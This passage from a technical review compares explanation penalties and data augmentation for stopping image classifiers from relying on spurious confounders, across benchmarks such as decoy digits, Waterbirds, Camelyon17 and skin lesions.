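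None of these three 2026 trials tested explanation penalties. In 2025, Bender and colleagues tested both a penalty and a form of augmentation under one protocol on five other datasets. CFKD, which trains on generated edits, came first by a wide margin on four of them. RR-ClArC, which penalises sensitivity to a learned direction in the activations, narrowly beat it on Camelyon17, which contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue. RR-ClArC had perfect labels for which images contained the confounder, and CFKD mostly had a nearly perfect teacher, so both had information that a practitioner with only masks would lack.

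## How the strength of the confounder changes the result

The best forms of augmentation improve relative to explanation penalties as the confounder matches the label more closely. The effect of the confounder's size is less clear because experimenters have changed other things at the same time.

"Strength" can mean three things. The *match rate* is the share of training images whose label the confounder alone predicts correctly. In the original decoy digits it is 100%, and repainting the squares on 5% of the digits in the wrong shades would lower it to 95%. The *pixel count* is the number of pixels that carry the confounder, for example 16 for the original square and 392 for a decoy that fills half the image. The *ease of learning* is how easily a model learns the confounder compared with the real feature. If a tiny handwritten copy of the digit replaced the grey square, the match rate and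 the pixel count would hardly change, but the confounder would be about as hard to learn as the digit itself.

Bender and colleagues (2025) and Delzer and Bender (2026) varied the match rate. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) also varied it in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, using pairs of objects in photographs. Petryk and colleagues (2022) did so with two versions of Waterbirds. Heo and colleagues (2023) analysed the pixel count mathematically and enlarged the decoy in their experiments. None of these studies varied the ease of learning by itself, although Delzer and Bender's datasets differ in it at the same match rate. The three benchmarks of Chang and colleagues (2021) differ in match rate, pixel count and ease of learning all at once, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of each factor separately.

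### CFKD against RR-ClArC

CFKD trains on generated edits that a teacher has checked, and RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to a learned direction in the activations. Sidney Bender, who invented CFKD, and Ole Delzer co-wrote both papers that compare the two methods. At high match rates, all five of CFKD's accuracies and four of RR-ClArC's five are identical in the two papers. The 2026 paper is therefore not an independent replication of the 2025 one.

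It does add a second version of four datasets, with a lower match rate. In the 98% version, the 800 training images include only eight exceptions per class. Bender and colleagues describe the same split as a correlation of 0.96. In the 74% version, the confounder appears in half of one class's images but only 2% of the other's. An image with the confounder almost certainly belongs to the first class, while an image without it could belong to either, much as with the skin patches. The follicle images keep their natural match rate of 82%.

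Each cell below gives the average accuracy over the four groups, then worst-group accuracy, both in percent. RR-ClArC had the true confounder labels.

| Dataset (confounder) | Match rate | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 98% | 51.1 / 1.8 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| | 74% | 68.1 / 12.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling faces (opacity of a watermark) | 98% | 51.3 / 7.3 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
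| | 74% | 59.4 / 1.0 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 98% | 72.7 / 38.2 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| | 74% | 76.2 / 40.6 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17 (colour cast of the hospital) | 98% | 55.3 / 9.2 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| | 74% | 75.4 / 42.1 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles (size) | 82% | 72.5 / 48.1 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Over the first four datasets, CFKD's average accuracy is 7.0 points higher than RR-ClArC's at 98% and 3.5 points higher at 74%. On worst-group accuracy, its mean lead falls from 6.7 points to zero. Most of this change comes from Squares, where CFKD leads by 15 points on average accuracy at 98% and trails by 1 at 74%. On blond hair, the lead grows from 5 points to 9.

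These are single runs, and RR-ClArC's scores vary widely by chance. On Squares at 98%, Delzer and Bender repeated the correction with confounder labels inferred from heatmaps. Nearly all of these labels were correct, yet the average accuracy rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, so a lead of less than about 7 points is weak evidence. Where the inferred labels were less accurate, RR-ClArC fell to 57.0% on smiling faces at 98% and to 68.8% on follicles, which is worse than no correction. Practitioners without confounder labels may care more that CFKD doesn't need them than that it leads in the table.

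Camelyon17 doesn't fit the pattern. RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy is 23 points higher than CFKD's at a confounder strength of 98% and 19 points higher at 74%. At 74%, neither method raised average accuracy, and CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender inspected the edited tissue images and could not tell what was wrong with them. Deep Feature Reweighting reached 81.8% on this dataset with only 32 balanced images.

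The quality of the edits also matters at 98%. With any of three older image editors, CFKD scored between 48.4% and 55.3% on Camelyon17, so RR-ClArC would have scored at least 26 points higher. Bender and colleagues also tried random edits by the same kind of diffusion model, with no teacher and no target, which left accuracy unchanged on three of the five datasets.

### From no correlation to a perfect one

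Bender and colleagues also trained networks at a range of match rates on Squares and smiling faces, always with 1,000 images. When the confounder was unrelated to the label, CFKD and RR-ClArC improved the network by similar amounts, although RR-ClArC needed an extensive search for settings. As the match rate rose, RR-ClArC's accuracy fell sharply, while CFKD's hardly changed on Squares and fell moderately on smiling faces.

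Part of this effect comes from the number of exceptions rather than their share. At a match rate of 98%, RR-ClArC has only eight exceptions per class to help it estimate the confounder's direction. A dataset ten times as large with the same match rate would have 80 per class. Consistent with this, when Bender and colleagues enlarged the dataset at a fixed match rate, RR-ClArC improved faster than CFKD, though it still performed worse. Someone with 100,000 images and a match rate of 98% is therefore in a much better position than these experiments suggest.

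At a match rate of 100%, RR-ClArC cannot run, because it needs at least one class that contains images both with and without the confounder. CFKD still works without any real counterexamples because it generates the missing combinations, provided that the image generator can draw a combination absent from its training images and that the teacher recognises it. The teacher was usually a network trained on balanced data, but no balanced data would exist at a match rate of 100%. Bender and colleagues also tested a human teacher and a mask-based one. Both worked, but they were tested only on Squares at a correlation of 0.6, which corresponds to a match rate of 80%.

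RR-ClArC's limit does not apply to penalties that use masks, because a mask directly specifies which pixels to ignore, even if no image breaks the link between confounder and label. The input-gradient penalty (RRR) works well on the original decoy digits, which have a match rate of 100%.

### Penalties and edits on object pairs

Plumb and colleagues used COCO, a collection of photographs with the objects outlined. The task was to detect one object, such as a tennis racket, and the confounder was another, such as a person. They built training sets of 2,000 photographs, with each object in half of them. The share of photographs with the second object that also showed the first ranged from 2.5% to 97.5%. They corrected a pretrained ResNet-18 and averaged the results over eight runs.

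Their comparison included two explanation penalties, RRR and the relevance-based CDEP, and their own form of augmentation, SPIRE, which adjusts the number of edited images to the match rate. In a set of 200 photographs with a match rate of 90%, 90 would show both a racket and a person, 90 neither, 10 only a racket and 10 only a person. SPIRE would remove or add objects to create 80 more images of each rare kind, so that all four groups have 90. An older method, QCEC, removes one of the two objects at random wherever it can. It would produce 90 images with both, 110 with neither and 55 with each object alone, so a racket would still appear in 62% of the images with a person and 33% of those without.

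SPIRE produced the most accurate networks whenever the share was at least 80% or at most 20%. At 40% and 60%, no method made much difference, presumably because the confounder was too weak to cause much harm. Most earlier methods helped only at 90% or more. QCEC and Gradient Supervision, another method that uses edited images, made the network's accuracy depend less on the second object, but at shares below 90% they lowered balanced accuracy compared with the original network.

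A share below 50% means that the second object signals the absence of the first, as a cat does for a tie. Neither penalty improved balanced accuracy in this range. QCEC is at a disadvantage here because removing objects can never produce a photograph with both a cat and a tie. The coloured patches on skin lesions are also this kind of confounder, because a patch signals the absence of cancer. Plumb and colleagues tried SPIRE on those images and raised average precision on balanced data from 71.0 to 76.4. This score is higher when a network ranks malignant lesions above benign ones. Too few malignant lesions have a patch, so they had to evaluate SPIRE partly on edited images. They included no penalty in that trial.

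The COCO experiment is the most direct comparison of mask-based penalties and augmentation at several match rates, and it favours augmentation. But SPIRE's inventors ran it, and they set a minimum of only 100 test photographs per group for each object pair. An accuracy of 80% measured on 100 photographs has a standard error of 4 points, although averaging over the pairs reduces this.

### Waterbirds without exceptions

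GALS, the input-gradient penalty of Petryk and colleagues, added only about 3 points to worst-group accuracy on the standard Waterbirds images. They also tested a version in which every background matches its bird, where GALS added about 15 points.

The gain is larger partly because the uncorrected network does worse, which leaves more for a correction to recover. Without the 240 exceptions, nothing in ordinary training favors the bird over the background. Still, the result shows that a penalty can remain useful when the labels alone contain no evidence against the confounder.

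Petryk and colleagues compared GALS with ordinary training, with a version that gives the rarer class more weight, and with a network that learns its own attention map, none of which uses edited images. Chang and colleagues tested edited images only on the 95% version. Edited images should also help more when the match is perfect, since putting birds on random backgrounds supplies the examples the training set lacks, but we can't tell from these two studies which method would gain more.

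### How many pixels carry the confounder

Heo and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows how a large confounder can make training with random noise (Avg-Ex) fail. The model is linear and predicts a number y from D confounder pixels and one real feature. Each confounder pixel equals y exactly. The real feature equals y plus natural noise with precision K (variance 1/K), so a higher K means a more reliable feature. Training adds independent noise with variance 1 to every confounder pixel.

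Let w be the weight on each confounder pixel and v the weight on the real feature. For the predictions to be right on average, the weights must add up to 1, so v + D·w = 1. The expected squared error is then

v²/K + D·w²

The error is smallest when each weight is proportional to the precision of its input, which is K for the real feature and 1 for a noisy confounder pixel. This gives

v = K / (K + D) and w = 1 / (K + D)

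Each pixel on its own has become unreliable, but the noise differs from pixel to pixel, so the model can average it away. The average of D noisy pixels has a noise variance of 1/D.

The proof leaves out the loss on the unedited images, which Avg-Ex also minimises. If both losses count equally, the same calculation gives v = K / (K + 2D), which is lower still. With K = 10, the weight on the real feature is as follows:

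| Confounder pixels (D) | Noisy images only | Noisy and unedited images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 16 (original decoy square) | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 392 (half an MNIST image) | 0.02 | 0.01 |

These numbers assume a linear model and one feature with K = 10. A neural network is not linear, and the many pixels of a real digit together have a higher precision than that one feature. The numbers also depend on the noise level. With a standard deviation of σ instead of 1, the weight in the middle column becomes Kσ² / (Kσ² + D). At σ = 2, the largest value that Heo and colleagues tried, the weight is still only 0.09 for half an image.

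Replacing the confounder pixels with values unrelated to y avoids the problem, because averaging them then gives no information about y and the best weight on them is zero for any D. If the original images are also kept in training, the model still relies somewhat on the confounder, but the confounder no longer dominates as D grows. If y has a variance of 1 and K is 10, the weight on the real feature never drops below 0.83. Adding the same random amount to every confounder pixel in an image also helps, since averaging can't cancel noise that all the pixels share. The weight on the real feature is then K / (K + 1) for any D, or 0.91 when K is 10.

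The proposition applies only to independent noise, although Heo and colleagues present it as a drawback of training on changed pixels in general. A worst-case search can push all the confounder pixels in the same direction. In the linear model, a change of κ per pixel then moves the prediction by κ times the pixels' total weight, regardless of how many pixels there are. In a real network, the search may miss the worst change, and Heo and colleagues argue that this becomes more likely as the masked region grows.

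The proposition also gives no reason to prefer an explanation penalty. In a linear model, the squared input-gradient penalty adds λ·D·w² to the loss, the same term that noise adds, with λ in place of σ². The penalty therefore gives the real feature a weight of Kλ / (Kλ + D). For a region covering half the image, this weight is 0.02 at λ = 1 and 0.96 at λ = 1,000. A larger region requires a larger λ, just as it requires stronger noise. Chang and colleagues' version divides the penalty by the number of masked pixels, so λ would have to grow with the square of D.

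For networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, Heo and colleagues also bound how much the output can change when the masked gradients are exactly zero at the training images. The bound grows with the overall size of the change to the masked pixels. If every masked pixel changes by the same amount, that size is proportional to the square root of the number of masked pixels, so the bound is about five times looser for half an image than for the original square.

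### Large confounders in experiments

The results on the decoy digits fit the argument about noise. The methods perform about equally well when the decoy is a small square, but when it covers half the image, adding noise does far worse than both RRR and the worst-case search (PGD-Ex). However, Heo and colleagues enlarged the decoy, randomly swapped its position and changed the test images at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pixel count.

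The study also used the images of sugar-beet leaves, where the confounder is the surrounding nutrient gel. In the test images, a single average colour replaced the gel. Worst-group accuracy, the lower of the accuracies on healthy and diseased leaves, was 54.8% with ordinary training, 68.2% with the RRR penalty and 78.5% with PGD-Ex, which uses worst-case augmentation. For this large natural confounder, worst-case augmentation clearly beat the penalty, by a 10-point margin that is many times the variation between runs.

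Plain noise reached 64.5% on the leaves, far better than Proposition 1 would suggest for such a large region. Heo and colleagues think that the network was using sharp, unstable patterns in the gel, which a little noise destroys. The proposition assumes that every pixel repeats the same information. A smooth colour across a whole background nearly meets that assumption, but an irregular texture does not. The effect of noise training therefore depends on how often the confounder's information recurs across the mask, which the number of masked pixels can overstate.

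### How easy the confounder is to learn

A network may not use the confounder even when the match rate is high. In 5 of Plumb and colleagues' 13 object pairs, balanced accuracy hardly fell as the match rate approached 100%. They left these pairs out of the comparison because there was little to correct.

Delzer and Bender's uncorrected networks differ in the same way. At a match rate of 98%, worst-group accuracy was 1.8% when the confounder was background brightness, 7.3% for a watermark's opacity, 9.2% for a colour cast and 38.2% for gender. They attribute the last figure to the visual complexity of gender, which a network has to infer from hair, make-up, beard and face shape. The area a confounder covers can't explain the differences, because the watermark covers a small corner and the background nearly the whole image, yet the two uncorrected networks had almost the same average accuracy.

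CFKD's lead over RR-ClArC in average accuracy does not rise or fall steadily as the confounder gets harder to learn. From the easiest confounder to the hardest, the lead is 15, 11, −3 and 5 points. The real features also differ, from the brightness of a square to signs of cancer in tissue, so these four datasets can't show how the confounder's ease of learning affects which method is more accurate.

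Pretraining can change how easy learning is, even when the images stay the same. Bender and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the outputs of UNI, a large pretrained model, for Camelyon17 at a match rate of 98%. Uncorrected accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 55.3% for a network trained from scratch. CFKD improved accuracy by 5 points with UNI, compared with 23 points for the network trained from scratch. They did not test a penalty on UNI. Most of the large gains from either method at extreme match rates come from networks trained from scratch on about a thousand images, so they may overstate what a user of a good pretrained model would gain.

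### Where the order changes

The experiments give little sign that penalties work better for weak confounders and augmentation for strong ones. CFKD and RR-ClArC perform similarly when there is no correlation, as do SPIRE and the two mask-based penalties at match rates near 50%. In both comparisons, augmentation does better as the correlation strengthens, with SPIRE's advantage appearing somewhere between 60% and 80%. The apparent reversal on Squares at 74% is too small to count. The main exception is Camelyon17, where the penalty does better on the worst group at both match rates.

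The ranking of the methods is more likely to reverse when the confounder's strength is varied by pixel count, but this depends on the type of augmentation. Randomised copies and RRR perform about equally on small squares. Independent noise should fall behind a well-tuned penalty as the decoy grows, and it does on the half-image decoy. Worst-case training, however, beats the penalty on the worst group for both the half-image decoy and the leaves. None of these studies tested a decoy of intermediate size under otherwise equal conditions, so the size at which noise stops being adequate is unknown.

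The decoy digits would be well suited to measuring this. One could enlarge the square in steps from 16 pixels to several hundred and vary the match rate from 50% to 100% at each size, keeping the network and test images the same. RRR, randomised copies and PGD-Ex would each need to be retuned at every step, because the best λ and κ are likely to change with size and match rate. Replacing the plain square with a small picture of a garment, one type for each digit, would add a confounder that is harder to learn at the same size and match rate.

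## Does using both help?

Adding an explanation penalty to augmentation usually changes accuracy by only a few points, sometimes for the worse. The big exception is the decoy that fills half of each digit image, where the combination nearly doubled worst-group accuracy.

Five papers report results for a penalty, a form of augmentation, and the two together. Two of them have not come up earlier in this report. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, extended the six-method trial of Friedrich and colleagues to combinations (XIL stands for explanatory interactive learning). Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, used photographs of men and women. The gain in the table is the difference between the combination's score and the better of the scores for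 its two parts, calculated before rounding. Scores are accuracies in percent unless the table gives another measure.

| Trial | Combination | Penalty alone | Augmentation alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues: Waterbirds, swapped backgrounds | Gradient penalty, inpainting and random background | 77.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 | +1.0 |
| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Next | Gradient penalty, inpainting | 48.5 | 50.0 | 49.9 | −0.1 |
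| | Gradient penalty, shuffled background | 48.5 | 53.3 | 52.8 | −0.5 |
| | Gradient penalty, both edits | 48.5 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +1.3 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations (AUC) | Gradient penalty, tiled fill | 72.2 | 70.4 | 74.0 | +1.8 |
| | Gradient penalty, shuffled background | 72.2 | 70.8 | 73.2 | +1.0 |
| | Gradient penalty, both edits | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 | +0.9 |
| Heo and colleagues: half-image decoy, average | RRR, PGD-Ex | 72.5 | 67.6 | 96.9 | +24.4 |
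| Half-image decoy, worst group | RRR, PGD-Ex | 46.2 | 51.4 | 95.8 | +44.4 |
| | RRR, IBP-Ex | 46.2 | 47.6 | 95.0 | +47.4 |
| | CDEP, PGD-Ex | 10.0 | 51.4 | 64.2 | +12.8 |
| | Integrated gradients, PGD-Ex | 17.6 | 51.4 | 62.1 | +10.7 |
| | Attention map, PGD-Ex (transformer) | 8.1 | 37.4 | 39.4 | +2.0 |
| Leaves, worst group | RRR, PGD-Ex | 68.2 | 78.5 | 76.7 | −1.8 |
| | RRR, IBP-Ex | 68.2 | 73.8 | 80.1 | +6.3 |
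| Skin lesions, worst group | RRR, PGD-Ex | 60.2 | 64.4 | 67.5 | +3.1 |
| | RRR, IBP-Ex | 60.2 | 64.2 | 65.2 | +1.0 |
| Salient-ImageNet, relative core sensitivity | RRR, PGD-Ex | 52.5 | 58.7 | 65.0 | +6.3 |
| *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*: small square, worst group | RRR, IBP-Ex | 85.4 | 83.7 | 88.1 | +2.6 |
| DermMNIST with patch, worst group | RRR, IBP-Ex | 68.3 | 67.5 | 70.1 | +1.8 |
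| Leaves, worst group | RRR, IBP-Ex | 64.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | +3.5 |
| Skin lesions, worst group | RRR, IBP-Ex | 63.0 | 69.6 | 70.9 | +1.3 |
| Friedrich and colleagues: clothes with small square | RRR, randomised copies | 89.4 | 87.7 | 89.3 | −0.1 |
| | RBR, randomised copies | 87.6 | 87.7 | 85.2 | −2.5 |
| | RRR-G, randomised copies | 78.6 | 87.7 | 86.4 | −1.3 |
| | CDEP, randomised copies | 76.7 | 87.7 | 86.1 | −1.6 |
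| Satriani and colleagues: men and women, best setting of each | RRR, CAIPI copies | 72.4 | 75.4 | 74.9 | −0.6 |

### Why the half-image decoy is different

On the half-image decoy, gradients measured by Heo and colleagues suggest that RRR weakens the network's response to the digit as well as the decoy, while worst-case training leaves some response to the decoy. With both losses, the network can't just flatten its response to the whole image, because it must still classify digits with altered decoys. Any remaining gradient on the decoy also adds to the loss. Heo and colleagues report that IBP-Ex with the penalty had a small gradient on the decoy and a small ratio of decoy to digit gradients, but they don't give the figures.

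The earlier example with a single masked pixel shows how the two losses complement each other. A 7 has a brightness of 80, a 3 has a brightness of 180, and the network answers "3" when z is positive. Suppose z rises in a straight line from −5 at 80 to +5 at 180, and worst-case training can change the pixel by at most κ = 30. The worst change takes the 7 to a brightness of 110, where z is −2 and the loss is only 0.13. Worst-case training therefore barely penalises this network, but the gradient penalty applies at both training images, where the slope is 0.1. If z is flat except for a jump between 120 and 140, the slope is zero at both training images, so only worst-case training can penalise the shortcut, and κ must be large enough, such as 60.

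With κ = 30, neither method would detect the jump, so adding a penalty does not make up for a κ that is too small. Consistent with this, the combination with λ = 1 averaged 58.5% in the experiments at κ = 0.1, about the same as the 59.5% it reached with practically no worst-case training. At κ = 1 it reached 95.1%, although PGD-Ex alone scored only 62.5% at that κ.

A penalty that doesn't improve accuracy on its own can still help when combined with another method. CDEP scored no better than ordinary training on these digits, but adding it to PGD-Ex raised average accuracy by 17 points. Adding a penalty on integrated gradients raised it by 13. The attention-map penalty showed no such benefit in a small vision transformer, where it raised worst-group accuracy by 2.0 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.5, both within the variation between runs.

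Random noise is a less promising partner for a gradient penalty. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) points out that the two are easy to combine, because the noise goes in before the image enters the network and the penalty uses gradients available at the end of the training step. But in the linear model of the previous section, both add the same term to the loss. With D confounder pixels and a real feature of precision K, the weight on the real feature becomes

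v = K(σ² + λ) / (K(σ² + λ) + D)

Combining noise with σ² = 1 and a penalty with λ = 1 is then equivalent to the penalty alone with λ = 2. For half an image and K = 10, this raises the weight from 0.02 to just 0.05.

### Smaller gains on leaves and skin lesions

On the sugar-beet leaves, adding RRR lowered PGD-Ex's worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. It raised IBP-Ex's by 6.3 points, well beyond the variation between runs. IBP-Ex with RRR was only 1.6 points above PGD-Ex alone, but the combination also trains faster than PGD-Ex, so it is the better choice for a network small enough for interval bounds.

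On skin lesions, PGD-Ex with RRR correctly classified 69.6% of benign lesions without a patch and 70.4% of cancers. The average, 70.0%, is about two points above ordinary training, while no single method in that trial gained as much as one point. Among 1,000 lesions without patches, benign and cancerous in the collection's proportions, this network would raise about 111 fewer false alarms than the ordinarily trained one but miss about 18 more cancers. Its worst-group accuracy is 3.1 points higher than that of PGD-Ex alone, but this gain is only slightly larger than its standard error.

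The painted-patch test provides no evidence that adding RRR to IBP-Ex reduced reliance on the patch. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches on benign lesions, accuracy fell by 16.9 points for IBP-Ex alone and by 17.1 points with RRR.

The results on Salient-ImageNet are more encouraging. Adding noise to the irrelevant region of the images lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for PGD-Ex, but by only 0.8 for the combination. The penalty alone (RRR) lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 96.4% to 88.3%, while the combination scored 94.6%. However, the test set had only about 150 images, a quarter of the roughly 600 in the six classes, so each image accounts for about 0.7 points.

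### A stronger penalty instead of a combination

In 2025, *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* repeated the comparison on four benchmarks, using IBP-Ex, RRR and the two combined. The combination beat either method alone on all four, but by at most 3.5 points on the worst group, and some of the single-method results varied by 10 or 20 points between runs. The combination's results varied less. On the leaf benchmark, their standard deviation was 5 points, compared with about 21 for either method alone, which matters to someone who can do only one training run.

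The same paper's R4 penalties, which limit the gradient throughout a neighbourhood of each image, often did better than the combination. Cert-R4 averaged 97.0% on digits with the small square, compared with 93.1% for the combination. It scored 78.2% against 70.2% on DermMNIST, and 82.3% against 76.0% on the worst group of leaves. On the worst group of skin lesions, Cert-R4 and the combination scored almost the same, while Rand-R4, the sampling version, scored 7 points higher than the combination. But Rand-R4 scored only 66.5% on the worst group of leaves, with a standard deviation of 29 points. No version of R4 was best on every dataset, and choosing among them adds to the tuning.

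The paper also proves that in a linear model with k irrelevant features, IBP-Ex's limit on their weights loosens in proportion to √k, while R4's does not. This doesn't establish that R4 is better than the combination, which also includes RRR. A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, so R4 and RRR limit the same quantity. Any theoretical advantage of R4 over the combination has to come from nonlinear functions.

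There is also no R4 result for the half-image decoy, where combining helped the most. Cert-R4 would be a natural candidate, because it covers changes away from the training image and needs no separate worst-case loss. Its interval arithmetic takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass. But it is sensitive to the number of layers, and the half-image trial used a deeper network than the one in which Cert-R4 did well.

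Another approach is to build the penalty from the edited images. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) pairs an image x with an edited version x′ that has a different label, and penalises the angle between the input gradient and the edit:

R = 1 − cos(∇f(x), x′ − x)

If the edit removes a bird and leaves the forest unchanged, x′ − x is zero at every forest pixel, so a gradient there increases the penalty. The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so a network can't reduce this penalty by shrinking all its gradients, as it can with RRR. But in Plumb and colleagues' trial on pairs of objects, this method lowered balanced accuracy unless the confounder was very strong.

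### Photographs: a second edit or a penalty?

On Waterbirds with swapped backgrounds, Chang and colleagues' combination of inpainting, random backgrounds and an explanation penalty scored 5 points higher than inpainting alone, the best single method. Adding random backgrounds accounted for four of those points, and the penalty for one. On matched backgrounds, accuracy was 94.8% with or without the penalty, compared with 98.4% for ordinary training. Chang and colleagues did not report a run with the penalty and only one kind of edit, so it is unclear whether the penalty could replace the second edit.

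The ImageNet-9 results give little reason to add the penalty. When Chang and colleagues added it to either kind of edit alone, Mixed-Next accuracy fell slightly. When they added it to both edits together, accuracy rose 1.3 points on Mixed-Next, about one standard error, but fell 0.2 points on Mixed-Rand, which also has wrong backgrounds. They conclude that the methods improve accuracy in different ways. That may be true of the two kinds of edit, but these figures are weak evidence that it is true of the penalty.

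The wildlife camera benchmark is the only photographic one where adding the penalty to an edit worked better than adding a second edit. At new locations, tiled fill with the penalty reached an AUC of 74.0, compared with 72.3 for tiled fill with shuffled backgrounds and 73.2 for all three together. At known locations, shuffled backgrounds with the penalty did best, at 88.5, about two points above the penalty alone. As with the penalty alone, some of the benefit may come from general smoothing.

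Adversarial backgrounds were the best single edit at new locations, but results got worse when Chang and colleagues combined them with tiled fill or the penalty. They suspect that adversarial images make the loss harder to minimise. This can't be a general rule, because PGD-Ex also trains on adversarial images and worked very well with a gradient penalty on the half-image decoy.

### Small squares, and penalties joined with one another

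Combining a penalty with augmentation usually doesn't help when the confounder is a small square, because one method alone leaves too little room for improvement. On the clothing images, RRR alone reached 89.4%, about the same as a network trained without squares. Friedrich and colleagues added randomised copies to four penalties and to HINT, which rewards attention to the right region. None of the five combinations beat the better of its parts on the clothing or digit images, and the best result on the digits was a tie. The copies did improve the weaker penalties. RRR-G rose from 78.6% to 86.4% on the clothing images, but the copies alone scored 87.7%, so it would have been better to leave out the penalty.

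They mainly wanted to combine several explanation penalties, adding up the losses with a separate λ for each, to get better explanations as well as higher accuracy. A single penalty mainly corrects the kind of heatmap it acts on. On the digits, RRR reduced the share of the square that input-gradient heatmaps highlighted from 23.1% to zero, but Grad-CAM heatmaps still highlighted 13.3% of it. Adding RRR-G reduced the Grad-CAM figure to 3.1%.

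The cleaner heatmaps rarely came with better predictions. RRR with RRR-G scored 98.1% on the digits and 86.9% on the clothes, compared with 98.8% and 89.4% for RRR alone. On the clothes, RRR with RBR was the only combination to score higher than RRR alone, by 0.1 points. RRR-G with CDEP scored higher than either penalty alone, but its score of 81.2% was far below RRR's. Adding HINT to RRR gave some of the cleanest heatmaps on the digits but lowered accuracy to 94.4%, the worst result of any method or combination in the trial. Since RRR alone had recovered all the accuracy lost to the square, a second penalty could do little except constrain the network further.

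### Classifying men and women

In February 2026, Satriani and colleagues tested a hybrid of CAIPI and the RRR penalty on a naturally occurring confounder. They selected 1,830 photographs from COCO, each showing one man or one woman, and masked everything except the person. They started from EfficientNet-B0, a standard pretrained network, and corrected it in rounds of five photographs. For each photograph, CAIPI added one, three or five copies with the background altered by operations such as colour inversion. The hybrid trained on such copies with the RRR penalty. The researchers used ground-truth masks in place of a human user.

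The table shows the most accurate setting of each method.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Heatmap weight on background (%) | Women's share of errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.6 | 74 | 53.8 |
| CAIPI copies | 75.4 | 70 | 52.8 |
| RRR | 72.4 | 64 | 53.0 |
| Hybrid | 74.9 | 54 | 53.2 |

The heatmap column uses Grad-CAM for CAIPI, but an attention map that the network learns in training for RRR and the hybrid. A fairer comparison uses Grad-CAM for all three, one copy per photograph, and photographs that the network had already classified correctly with high confidence. The background then received 71% of the heatmap weight with CAIPI, 67% with RRR and 51% with the hybrid, while accuracy was 72.9%, 71.1% and 73.3%. The hybrid clearly moved the heatmaps towards the person. But Satriani and colleagues describe the penalty as acting on these same heatmaps, so the measure favours the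 penalty over CAIPI.

The accuracy figures don't show which method is better. The paper reports a test set of 257 photographs, but the accuracies for CAIPI and the uncorrected network all correspond to whole numbers of photographs out of 118. If the test set had 118 photographs, CAIPI classified one more correctly than the uncorrected network. The figures for RRR and the hybrid don't correspond to whole numbers out of either 118 or 257, so they may not come from the same test. Changing which photographs were corrected also affected accuracy by more than these small differences. With one copy each of photographs that the network was unsure about, CAIPI scored 75.4% and the Grad-CAM hybrid 70.0%.

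The effect on gender bias is equally uncertain. In the table, women's share of the errors fell by about one percentage point or less, a difference of less than one photograph. The test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs and have the same links between background and gender, so a network that stopped using the background could lose accuracy here and still do better elsewhere. Because the masks treat clothes as part of the person, none of these methods discourages reliance on clothes.

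### When the extra work pays

In Heo and colleagues' timings, adding RRR makes a run of PGD-Ex about 40% longer and a run of IBP-Ex about 60% longer. Trying five values of κ for PGD-Ex with RRR at a fixed λ takes as long as 35 ordinary runs, about 10 more than without RRR. Trying four values of λ for each κ raises the total to 140. Heo and colleagues set λ to 1 whenever they added RRR to IBP-Ex, and on the half-image decoy, combining RRR with PGD-Ex worked well for λ from 0.1 to 5. It is therefore reasonable to start with λ = 1 and search only over κ, although *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* found that the combination can depend heavily on weight decay, which may need its own search.

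Using both methods is easiest to justify when the mask covers a large part of the image and worst-case training alone still does badly on unconfounded validation images. This is true of the half-image decoy, where even half the gain seen would be worth the extra computing time. For a small patch, it makes sense to try one well-tuned method first and stop if it matches a network trained without the confounder. For photographs with misleading backgrounds, it is usually better to add a second kind of edit before a penalty, since the edit gained more on Waterbirds and needs no λ. If the edits bring little improvement, as on the wildlife cameras, a gradient penalty can be tested with one more run.

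## How many masks are needed, and how to check that the correction worked

Explanation penalties can work with far fewer masks than randomised copies need, at least when the confounder is a small square, and the input-gradient penalty also works better when masks are incomplete. But accuracy can rise for reasons other than the masks, and the network may still be using the confounder even when the heatmap is clean.

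### How many masks

In 2017, Ross and colleagues varied the number of masks on toy images of 5 by 5 coloured pixels. Two rules predicted the class equally well: whether the four corners had the same colour, and whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Networks trained normally always used the corners. An input-gradient penalty (RRR) on the corners made the network switch to the top row, but only when about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, had masks.

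Fifty masked images were enough when every batch included some of them. Training used batches of 256 images, so 50 masked images in a dataset of about 20,000 average 0.64 per batch. If they are spread at random, about half of the batches contain none, and the penalty has no effect in those steps.

In their 2022 trial on decoy digits and clothes, Friedrich and colleagues also trained with masks for random subsets of the 60,000 training images. RRR needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the square, while randomised copies (CE) needed many more. This may be because adding copies only gradually weakens the link between the square and the label. With one copy for each of 60 masked images, the square still matches the label in 99.9% of the training images, and with 6,000 copies the figure is still about 91%.

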